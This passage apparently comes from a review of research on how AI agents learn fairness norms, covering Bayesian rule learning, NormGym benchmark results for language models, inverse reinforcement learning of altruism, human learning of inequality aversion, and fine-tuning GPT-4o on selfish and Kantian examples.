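(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.20

Each additional time someone leaves a last apple, the odds in favour of the rule rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The probability rises to 54 percent, then 85, then 96, passing the 95 percent threshold at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a rule as learned. If someone then takes a last apple, the odds fall by a factor of 16 and the probability drops to 63 percent.

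In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's main experiment, one learner shared an environment with three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps. The researchers note that agents learning from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because their learner starts with a list of possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of how its world works.

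The learner also inferred many rules that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of its inferred rules were real, or about 4 out of 13. For instance, learners inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because regular cleaning kept it from ever getting that dirty. The method also updates each rule separately, so evidence for one rule raises the probability of others that overlap with it.

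The learner did poorly on the real rule closest to a fairness norm, which required farmers to pay the cleaner in apples for its work. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed. The learner often took these missed payments as evidence that the rule didn't exist, so its confidence in the rule averaged only 40 percent at the end.

Restraint is also ambiguous evidence of a rule, so this method may attribute an agent's sharing to one even if the agent shares only because it dislikes being ahead. Inferring preferences from behaviour requires different methods.

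Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules outlast the agents that know them. Six agents died in turn, and newcomers that knew none of the rules replaced them. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. All six agents could demonstrate a prohibition, while only the two in a given role could demonstrate that role's duties. The agents also kept switching between the rules they followed, which often made them abandon a duty halfway. This may be a problem for fairness norms, since many of them require someone to pay or do a share of the work.

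These agents did not punish each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each one a built-in penalty for breaking a rule it believed existed, and they argue that developers can often build such a motive into a machine. When developers can't, sanctions would provide both a motive to comply and further evidence that the rule exists.

### What silly rules are for

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that knew no rules, and the agents came to agree on some. Many of these were what researchers call "silly rules", which have no function. Human societies also have many silly rules, such as those about what to wear on one's head or which words are rude, and people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

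In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) report that silly rules, which ban harmless behavior, can help a group learn important ones. Their agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so its danger was hard to learn by trial and error. Koster and colleagues report that agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo and other agents punished it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the group's returns further. They think this happened because the silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing, and agents learn to comply only after others have learned to enforce. The group wastes some effort on the harmless berry, but Koster and colleagues argue that learning the important rule faster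 can easily make up for this.

Newcomers may also learn from silly rules, since someone who sees people enforce a pointless rule has reason to think that they will enforce the others too. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on how silly rules can help keep a system of norms stable.

Arbitrary norms are also useful for testing whether an AI system can learn norms from a group. A language model that divides a sum evenly may be repeating something from its training data, but it could not have learned from that data that everyone in a particular café has to leave by the left door.

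### NormGym

Li and colleagues used such rules to test normative competence, the ability to work out what a community permits from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and to act on it. In NormGym, a newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. Its errand has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms is in force, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see for one step. Simple programs control the other agents, at least one of which ignores the norm so that the newcomer has violations to learn from.

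| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue zigzags away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | At most two agents may occupy a marked zone |

The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm. At each step, the language model that controls it receives a picture and a description of the scene, chooses to move or wait, and writes its best guess at the norm. Its memory holds the last ten steps and up to five older ones that involved a sanction.

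The model then plays six test episodes using its final guess, which it can no longer revise. Three take place in the café and three somewhere new, such as a bank or a library, all with new starting positions and goals. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violation. The percentages of joint successes were as follows:

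| | All norms, café | All norms, new places | Allocation, café | Allocation, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 30.3 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 48.5 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 84.8 | 87.8 |

The four smaller open models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 4 percent overall. For the strongest models, finding out the norm was most of the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the café more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm. The models could mostly apply what they did learn in new places. The human figures use only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so they do not describe a typical person.

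Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch, one per norm, for a million steps each. Reaching a goal added 10 points, a violation subtracted 20 and a collision subtracted 5. Joint success in the café was 8.0 or 12.7 percent, depending on the type of network. The networks reached nearly all their goals there without the penalties, but with the penalties they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. An agent can avoid sanctions by hardly doing anything, but it then learns little about what the group allows.

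### Learning from one's own violations

To see what the language models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every guess for accuracy. In a sample of its scores, human raters agreed with about 70 percent and disagreed with about 14 percent. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, but the models kept breaking the norms and being sanctioned for it.

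A model's guesses about the norms improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came closer than that 173 times without being sanctioned. Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the guess, but GPT-5.6 Sol revised it only after being sanctioned for one of its own moves. Human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

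How the test presents the evidence may explain part of this. A model's own sanctions are reported as text in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues describe the public markers as part of the image. A model that reads text better than images would then learn more from its own violations than from the markers, even if it could reason equally well about both kinds of evidence. The short memory also makes it hard to accumulate evidence from many acts of compliance, which the Bayesian learner does automatically.

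Like the Bayesian learner, the models inferred rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules and classified 43 percent of those rules as additions with no basis in the real norm. In one case, Opus 5 correctly inferred the shape of the queue but added a rule that agents had to keep out of certain areas.

### Training on recorded moments

Li and colleagues then tried to improve a small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They trained it on 33 of the norms, separately for each family, and tested it on the other 17. The three training exercises were picking the norm from a list, choosing a good move that complies with the norm, and judging whether another agent's move breaks it. They also trained a version on both moves and judgements. The table shows accuracy on the exercises and joint success in the café, both with held-out norms.

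| Exercise | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) | Joint success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm | 16.6 | 47.0 | 3.9 |
| Choose a move | 26.0 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Choose and judge moves | 39.7 | 70.2 | 13.7 |

The untrained model had a joint success rate of 0.0 percent. The best version reached 13.7 percent, or 7 successes in 51 episodes, and the other versions differed from each other by one or two episodes. Training clearly made the model better at the exercises but hardly helped it learn a new norm on its own. It still barely revised its guesses when it watched other agents.

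The model trained on snapshots of recorded episodes rather than in live play. Each snapshot showed one moment and the history up to it. The model gave a single answer, and a program scored it. For some exercises, Li and colleagues added new recordings of the model's own play every 20 updates, but they still rewarded single answers and not the outcome of a whole episode. The model was therefore not rewarded for behavior such as watching the others for a while before it moved. Training in live communities or training a larger model might work better.

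### Only some of the norms resemble fairness

Real communities are harder to learn from than NormGym, where norms never change during an episode and sanctions are immediate and visible to everyone. In a real community, a person who resents getting the smaller share may say nothing, or complain a week later to someone else.

Most of the norms also have nothing to do with fairness. Only the allocation family concerns who gets what, and it was Claude Opus 5's weakest, with 10 successes in 33 episodes in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol had 16, although Opus 5 did better overall. These are too few episodes to conclude that either model is better at learning how groups share things.

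Even in this family, the norms only loosely resemble fairness. Four of the 11 limit how many agents may occupy a zone or fix the order in which seats fill up, which is at least similar to taking turns. The other seven depend on the colour of an agent's shirt. Under one of them, agents in orange have to sit in the top left of the room, those in green in the bottom left and those in blue in the bottom right. A newcomer succeeds by sitting in its assigned section, and its score would be the same if one section had all the good seats.

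## Inferring a sense of fairness from demonstrations

A learner that has only a record of other agents' play cannot break a rule to see whether anyone objects, as a newcomer in NormGym can. If the record holds a thousand ultimatum games in which the proposer offered 5 units out of 10, the learner can copy the offer or try to work out what the proposers wanted.

### Copying an act and inferring its aim

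A simpler approach is to copy the demonstrator. In behavioural cloning, a program trains on a record of demonstrations until it can predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation, and then does the same. It doesn't have to work out why the demonstrator acted that way, and it can work well in situations like those in the record. But a program trained on a thousand even splits between two players has little basis for deciding how to divide 10 units among three, or what to do when one of the players did all the work.

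Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. The program observes behaviour and infers the rewards that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. It can then pursue those rewards in situations the demonstrator never faced.

*Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) builds on an early method by Abbeel and Ng. The designer lists features of an outcome that the demonstrator might care about, and the program has to find how much weight the demonstrator gives to each. It starts with arbitrary behaviour and looks for the weights that best separate the demonstrator's results from its own. It then learns the behaviour that scores highest on those weights, and repeats both steps until even the best weights barely separate the two sets of results.

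Blandin and Kash applied this to the other sense of fairness, in which a classifier treats demographic groups equally. Their demonstrators were algorithms that predicted people's incomes while limiting differences between racial groups. They learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train new classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. On most measures, the new classifiers' results were closer to those of algorithms trained in Mississippi than the results of classifiers that copied the Massachusetts decisions were. They also applied weights learned from income data to house values, where a classifier that copied decisions could make no predictions.

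To infer what people want from what they do, a learner has to know or assume what they believe. This difficulty arises in bargaining games, and Blandin and Kash met it too. Their demonstrators made mistakes because they could not see the true incomes. A program that could see the incomes would have treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, so Blandin and Kash made theirs choose as if it could not see the incomes either.

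### Why the proposer offered half

An offer of 5 out of 10 could come from a proposer with a β above 0.5 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, or from a selfish one who fears the responder would refuse a lower offer.

Suppose a proposer is sure that the responder will accept 5, and thinks that he will accept 4 with probability p. If she offers 4 and he accepts, she keeps 6 and is 2 ahead, which is worth 6 − 2β to her. If he refuses, she gets nothing. So she prefers to offer 5 if p is below 5/(6 − 2β).

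| β | Value to her of keeping 6 | She offers 5 rather than 4 if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Every row of the table is consistent with her offering an even split. The less she minds getting more than the other player, the more she must fear a refusal to make that offer. Seeing a thousand more even splits would therefore not favour one row over another.

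If the learner also knew that responders accept 4 in 95 percent of cases, and that proposers know this, then it could infer that a proposer who still offers 5 has a β of at least about 0.37. But a record in which everyone offers 5 contains no offers of 4, so the learner can't estimate from it how often responders accept them.

A dictator game is more informative because the recipient can't refuse, so the proposer's beliefs about refusal don't affect what she gives. By the formula, she gives half if her β is above 0.5 (fair-minded) and keeps everything if it is below (selfish). Suppose the learner initially considers the two types equally likely and allows for errors by assuming that a fair-minded proposer gives half 90 percent of the time and a selfish one 10 percent. One even split then raises the probability that she is fair-minded from 50 to 90 percent, and a second raises it to almost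 99.

The learner would need a richer formula to learn from real people, because this one can only treat a gift of 2 or 3 out of 10 as a mistake. To tell a fairness preference from a fairness norm, it would also need records of how the same person acts as other people's expectations change.

A wrong inference about why a demonstrator shares can greatly change how a program treats people who have no power to refuse. If the program attributes the sharing to fear of refusal when the real motive was fairness, it will take everything from these people. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will share with them.

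### A record without defections

Demonstrations of reciprocity have a similar problem. Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate in every round because neither defects first, so their record looks the same as that of two unconditional cooperators. A system that learns by copying them can learn to cooperate after mutual cooperation, but it never sees how to respond to a defection. It might well keep cooperating, because it has no example of anything else.

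With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat earns 9 points in ten rounds against a partner that always defects, and the partner earns 14. A copier that keeps cooperating with the same partner earns nothing, and the partner earns 50.

Inferring the players' rewards from this record doesn't solve the problem either. A player might always cooperate because she cares about her partner, or because she is selfish and expects retaliation if she defects. An even offer is ambiguous in the same way, since either a caring or a selfish proposer might make one.

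Records of play with other partners would help. The following table shows what four strategies do in five rounds against a partner whose moves are fixed in advance. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects only in round 2 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | CCCCC | CCCCC | CCCCC |
| Tit-for-tat | CCCCC | CCDCC | CDDDD |
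| Defecting for good after one defection | CCCCC | CCDDD | CDDDD |
| Pavlov | CCCCC | CCDDD | CDCDC |

All four strategies look the same when the partner cooperates. If the partner defects once and then makes up for it, the demonstrator's response shows whether she retaliates and whether she forgives. Distinguishing Pavlov from a player who never forgives requires a partner who keeps defecting. A useful set of demonstrations should therefore include both kinds of defection and show the demonstrator's response for several rounds afterwards.

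Some of this evidence can come from accidents, since a long record of games will show how players react when their partners occasionally defect by mistake. A developer who removes the unpleasant games so that the program won't learn bad habits also removes this evidence. Similarly, if every proposer in an ultimatum game offers 5, no responder has a reason to refuse, and the learner doesn't find out how a fair-minded responder would react to an offer of 2.

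### Changing partners to separate motives

An agent may also help another because it happens to enjoy the task. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate such private motives from concern for others by observing agents with different partners. They developed the theory further in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In their model, each agent maximises:

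total reward = own private reward + λ × average private reward of the others

An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish. With a λ of 1, it cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and at −1, it values lowering their average reward as much as raising its own. The learner has to infer both λ and the private rewards.

The 2025 paper calls λ a fairness level and the 2026 paper calls it an altruism level. Altruism is the better word, because in a two-player game an agent with a λ of 1 cares only about the players' total payoff, like a Bayesian Reciprocator that is certain of its partner. The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't reduce to a single λ. With two players, the one who is ahead acts as if λ were β/(1 − β), which is 1 when β is 0.5, and the one who is behind acts as if it were −α/(1 + α), which is about −0.33 when α is 0.5. A person who dislikes inequality would therefore look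 altruistic when she is ahead and spiteful when she is behind, and a learner that fits a single λ to both cases would misdescribe her. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave altruism that varies with the situation to future work.

To see why partners matter, suppose Alice and Bob work in a kitchen and Alice keeps bringing Bob clean plates. She may like tidying up, or she may want to help Bob serve soup. Suppose she then works with Carol, who has no use for plates. If Alice still brings them, she probably likes tidying up. If she stops, she was probably trying to help Bob.

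Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. A learner that observes each agent in two groups can recover the altruism levels exactly, and the private rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices, provided the behaviour in the two groups differs enough. One more agent than the game requires is enough. In a two-player game, for example, Alice, Bob and Carol can form three pairs, and each of them appears in two. With only one group, the private rewards can remain ambiguous even if the learner already knows how altruistic everyone is.

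The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly how the agents behave in each group, and that this behaviour is in equilibrium, with better actions more likely than worse ones. It also assumes that agents know each other's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Changing partners could also expose the proposer who offers half out of fear of rejection, but only if she knew whom she was facing. She would have no reason to offer half to a responder who was known to accept anything.

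### How the inference works

Real records are short and the agents in them make mistakes, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to every combination of private rewards and altruism levels. One method calculates how agents with a given combination would play in equilibrium and how likely they would be to produce the record. This takes a lot of computation because the method has to find the equilibrium again for each combination.

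The method they recommend avoids that. It first estimates from the record how each agent tends to act in each situation. It then measures, for every combination of rewards and altruism levels, how far this behaviour is from a sensible response to what the other agents do. The plausibility of a combination is proportional to:

prior plausibility × e^(−c × gap)

The constant c sets how strictly agents are assumed to act in line with their rewards. If c is 2, a combination with a gap of 0.1 is about six times as plausible as one with a gap of 1, other things being equal. The method multiplies the results across groups, so an explanation that fits Alice's behaviour with Bob but not with Carol becomes unlikely.

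### Tests in random games and kitchens

The 2025 paper uses a cooking game in which two players at a time collect tomatoes, cook them and deliver soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis observed three simulated agents, with altruism levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, in all possible pairs, and their estimates converged on the correct values as the data accumulated. When they observed only one pair, altruism was practically impossible to identify even with many demonstrations, and the average estimate was worse than a random guess. All the agents had the same private reward, one point for each soup they delivered, which made the task easier than it might be in practice.

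In their 2026 experiments, Villin and Dimitrakakis gave agents different private rewards. For random three-player games with 512 possible states, they drew players from a pool of four agents, who could form four groups of three. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is the expected error of a random guess. From 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps each, the recommended method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when the records covered all four groups and 0.352 when they covered only one.

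The slower method gained much less from the extra groups. Its error was 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, so in these games it could infer altruism fairly well even when partners never changed. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its estimates got worse with more data. How much varied groups help in practice therefore depends on the method and the game, even though the proof applies to both.

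A second cooking game tested whether a program could learn to be helpful from unhelpful chefs. One chef got a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it and a third for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' private rewards from 1,000 recorded games, then replaced one chef with a program and set its altruism to values from −8 to 8. They compared its partner's payoff with what the partner would have got with a program that knew the true rewards. The errors are shown below. MAMQL is an earlier method of inverse reinforcement learning for several agents.

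| | Altruism | Private rewards | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Recommended method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

Cloning was bound to do badly here, since a copy of an unhelpful chef has no setting that makes it helpful. The result for MAMQL is more worrying. When Villin and Dimitrakakis set its program to be more altruistic, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse, because the program had inferred its partner's goals incorrectly.

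The successful program learned what the chefs wanted, but its altruism came from the designers, who chose how much weight to give those wants. This is useful when the available demonstrators behave badly, but it leaves the designers to set the standard of conduct, as the built-in rewards of Hughes and colleagues did.

In all these tests, the agents were simulations that behaved much as the methods assume, but people may not behave that way. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to people who could share onions with others in an online cooking game. It inferred separate rewards for Latino and White American participants, and these were consistent with how much each group had shared. But participants also shared significantly more after a computer-controlled player had helped them in the previous round, which looks like reciprocity. A model that gives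 each person a fixed level of altruism cannot represent this.

### People who learn from a teacher

Psychologists have tested whether people infer a preference for fairness from another person's choices, and whether they then adopt it. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, each with 200 participants in the United States.

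Participants first responded to ultimatum offers for themselves. The proposers were fictitious, and the responder's share was about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100. Participants often refused the small shares but rarely the large ones. Next they responded on behalf of another person, the "teacher", with no money of their own at stake. After each choice, they learned whether the teacher would have preferred to accept or refuse. For half the participants, the teacher usually refused only offers that gave her less than the proposer. For the other half, she also tended to refuse offers that gave her more. Finally, everyone responded for themselves again.

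In the first experiment, participants whose teacher refused generous offers became more likely to refuse them too. Their refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for a share of 70, and by 15 points more for a share of 90. They also came to rate these offers as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale relative to the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how their responses to even or disadvantageous offers changed.

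The second experiment tested whether participants had learned something more general than how to respond to each offer. This time they got no feedback on shares of 90. Participants whose teacher refused shares of 70 still became more likely to refuse 90 for themselves, by 12 points relative to the other group.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts this kind of generalisation. Accepting 70 when the proposer gets 30 is worth 70 − 40β, so only someone with a β above 1.75 refuses. Accepting 90 is worth 90 − 80β, which someone refuses if their β is above 1.125, so anyone who refuses 70 should also refuse 90. Both thresholds exceed the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible, but Zhang and colleagues allowed β to go up to 10.

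They compared seven models of how participants chose for the teacher. In the most successful one, the learner infers the teacher's α and β. It adjusts its estimates after each response, because a refusal implies a minimum for one of the two values and an acceptance implies a maximum. This model fitted better than both a reinforcement learning model that treats each type of offer separately and a version that applies what it learns to similar offers. Even a model with fixed values of α and β, which learns nothing, fitted better than the three simplest learning models. The best model may therefore owe part of its success to its formula for how people respond to unequal offers, rather than to its account of learning.

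### Did the participants acquire a new preference?

The editors of *eLife*, which published Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judged the evidence for the main claims incomplete. A reviewer objected that there was no group without a teacher. A difference between the two groups could arise because one teacher taught people to refuse generous offers, or because the other taught them to accept. In the first experiment, refusals of generous offers changed noticeably only in the group whose teacher refused them, which favours the intended explanation that people learned to refuse. In the second, the difference for shares of 90 arose because refusals fell in the other group.

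Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which a teacher with random preferences had little effect on how often people refused offers, but they agree that future work needs stricter controls. Feedback from a teacher clearly influenced what people did, but it is less certain whether it can give them a new aversion to getting more than others.

The reviewer also doubted that the successful model describes how people learn. By the reviewer's calculation, the model implies that learners would end up refusing at most half of the 70–30 offers that favour the proposer, although the teacher refuses three quarters of them. A simpler learner that weights features of an offer, such as each side's payment, could also generalise from 70–30 to 90–10 offers without representing the teacher's preferences. The version with similar offers that Zhang and colleagues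 tested is only one such alternative.

The models also describe only the choices that participants made for the teacher. The reviewer noted that the final paper does not link how much participants adapted to the teacher to how much their own choices changed afterwards. Somebody can know which offers a friend would refuse and still accept them herself. Similarly, a program that has inferred a demonstrator's β does not act on that value until a designer makes it do so.

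## Training language models on examples and ratings of fair conduct

Developers usually train a language model to give answers like the ones that people wrote or preferred, without trying to infer why a demonstrator acts fairly. The model learns patterns of fair conduct along with patterns of tone and grammar.

### Where a model's habits come from

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. That text includes both pleas for even splits and advice on beating down a seller's price, so a model that predicts it well can continue either kind of text. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues cite work by Horton in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reproduced well-known results from dictator games and questions about fairness. Its answers changed when the prompt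 gave it a different ideology.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers write or select good answers to sample prompts and train the model to produce them. This is behavioural cloning with text. If every chosen answer about splitting rent among flatmates takes room size into account, the model will tend to do the same.

Models from the same company can behave in opposite ways. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to two of the company's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. GPT-4o cooperated nearly every time, while the reasoning models almost never did. In the ultimatum game, the reasoning models accepted uneven offers, as a selfish player would. The models differ in both design and training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in behavior.

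### From ratings to a reward

Developers also collect preference data, for example by having a rater pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts such choices. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, use the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

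Suppose raters compare two proposals for dividing 10 units, one 5–5 and one 8–2, and 75 percent of them prefer the even split. Under the formula, the even split then scores about 1.1 higher than the 8–2 split. If 95 percent prefer it, the gap is about 2.9. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

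The score combines everything the raters cared about into one number, so a charming answer that proposes an 8–2 split may score higher than a clumsy one that proposes 5–5. It also doesn't record why raters preferred an answer. If the even splits in the data happen to be more politely worded, the reward model may learn to reward politeness.

### What a rater can judge

A rater who sees a single answer can tell whether a proposed split is even and whether the reasons for it fit the facts in the prompt, but she usually can't see what happens next. Suppose Alice asks a model to write to Bob about a $1,000 prize they won together, and the model claims $700 for her because she wrote the entry. A rater may find the letter persuasive, but she won't see whether Bob refuses, or accepts and then declines to work with Alice again. A model that learned by interacting with Bob would get less reward in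 either case.

Retaliation is also hard to judge from one answer. After a partner defects, the forgiving reply may look kinder, but a model that always forgives is easy to exploit. Lu and colleagues note that developers designed the usual feedback methods mainly for an assistant serving a single user, and that this feedback may not capture payoffs or what other agents will do.

Raters can compare longer records. In Adikari and colleagues' method, which they tested on simulated robots and other control tasks, a teacher compares two stretches of behaviour, and a stretch's score is the sum of its steps' scores. Developers could collect ratings of whole negotiations in a similar way, but raters would need much longer to read each comparison. Each record would also have to include the other party's reaction.

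Raters also have nothing of their own at stake. The younger children in Smith and colleagues' study endorsed equal sharing but kept most of their own stickers, and ratings are closer to that endorsement than to how the children actually shared.

### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues tested how far a small set of examples could change GPT-4o's behaviour in three games. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player can invest, which increases the total, and the second player returns part of the money or keeps it all. In their version of the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between a 50–50 split and one uneven split, set in advance at somewhere from 60–40 to 85–15. If the responder refuses, each player gets 10.

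They trained two copies of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Nobody played the game to produce these examples. Lu and colleagues generated payoffs and calculated the best strategy under a formula. For one copy, the formula was a selfish player's expected payoff. For the other, it described a Kantian player, who also considers what she would get if everyone acted as she does:

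U = ½ × expected payoff against likely opponents + ½ × payoff against a copy of herself

Each example gave the payoffs, a step-by-step calculation and the best strategy. In one example, each player got 81 if both cooperated and 38 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 90 and the cooperator got 34. The calculation assumed that 28 percent of second players cooperate after the first player cooperates and 11 percent cooperate after a defection, which is what people in an earlier experiment had expected. A selfish first player can then expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting, so she cooperates. As the second player she always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

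With the same payoffs, a Kantian player also cooperates first, but she then repays cooperation. If she didn't, she would earn about 1.5 more on average against the opponents she expects, but her average against a copy of herself would fall from 81 to 62. She still defects after a defection, since a copy of herself would never defect first. The Kantian formula therefore produces reciprocity in this case.

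For four fifths of the examples, Lu and colleagues picked payoffs that would lead the intended player to choose differently from other types, such as altruists or players who dislike inequality. They then ran each version of the three games 50 times with each model and compared the results with those of 112 people in the earlier experiment. The table shows the percentage of times each made the listed choice.

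| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Repays cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Invests in the trust game | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Proposes an even split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts an uneven split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

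The clearest change was in how the second player responded to cooperation. The selfish copy stopped repaying it, while the Kantian copy usually repaid it. The Kantian copy also adjusted to the payoffs. It repaid cooperation only 32 percent of the time when a lone defector got 90, the cooperator got 10, and mutual cooperation gave each player 45. This fits the formula, because two players who both cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second average 50 each, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. Without further training, GPT-4o remained highly cooperative whether the prompt described a rational or a moral character, and it showed no such consistent response to payoffs.

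The selfish copy's first moves are less impressive. It cooperated in all six versions of the game, although the percentages used in its training would make this the better choice in only one. The copy's own estimate of the chance that a second player would cooperate after being defected against was 46 percent, which would make defecting first more profitable in every version. Lu and colleagues suspect that they selected too many examples in which a selfish player should cooperate first. If so, the copy may have learned to give the most common answer without calculating which move was more profitable.

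### Why the selfish copy split evenly

The selfish copy proposed an even split in every ultimatum game. If the alternative is 80–20, a selfish proposer gets 80 when the responder accepts and 10 when he refuses, so she should propose it only if she thinks the chance he will accept is above 57 percent. The selfish copy estimated that chance at 32 percent. Its estimates were below the threshold in all six versions, which made an even split the selfish choice, as it was for the proposer who offers half for fear of refusal.

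The selfish copy underestimated how often people would accept the 80–20 split. They accepted it 88 percent of the time, and proposing it would have earned about 72 on average instead of 50. The copy's training included no ultimatum games, so nothing corrected its estimates. A reward-maximiser that learned by bargaining with those people would have found that the 80–20 split earned more and stopped offering half. In this case, learning only from examples may have left the model fairer than bargaining with people would have.

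But the even splits may also be left over from earlier training. GPT-4o already proposed them 96 percent of the time, although by its own predictions the uneven split would have earned more in three of the six versions. The Kantian copy always proposed an even split in a test without cues about its identity, even though it predicted that responders would accept the uneven one.

According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian proposer should choose the uneven split. Someone who plays both roles against a copy of herself averages 50 with either split, so the uneven one doesn't lower her average there, and it earns her more against opponents who are likely to accept. A dictator game, in which the recipient can't reject the offer, would help show whether proposers who split evenly do so out of habit or to avoid rejection.

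The copies' behaviour as responders fits neither formula. Accepting even the 85–15 split gives the responder 15 instead of 10, so both a selfish and a Kantian responder should accept every offer. But the selfish copy always refused this split and the Kantian copy refused it 98 percent of the time, while GPT-4o refused it 46 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues describe the selfish copy's overall acceptance rate as consistent with its expectations about the other player, but a responder moves last, so those expectations shouldn't affect its choice.

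The selfish copy did no better in the trust game. A selfish second player should keep all the money, but the copy returned some of it more than half the time. It returned money in 77 percent of games when keeping everything would have paid 90, but in only 33 percent when keeping everything would have paid 80.

Lu and colleagues also summarised each model's choices with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, adding a term for Kantian concern. Their estimate of β, the dislike of having more than others, was 0.61 for GPT-4o, 0.22 for the selfish copy, 0.44 for the Kantian copy and 0.24 for people. The training formulas for both copies had set β to 0. The estimated weight on Kantian concern was 0.41 for the Kantian copy, close to the intended 0.5, but 0.17 for the selfish copy, whose training examples gave it no weight. Lu and colleagues warn that these numbers summarise behaviour and do not measure anything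 inside the model.

### Self-driving cars and competing firms

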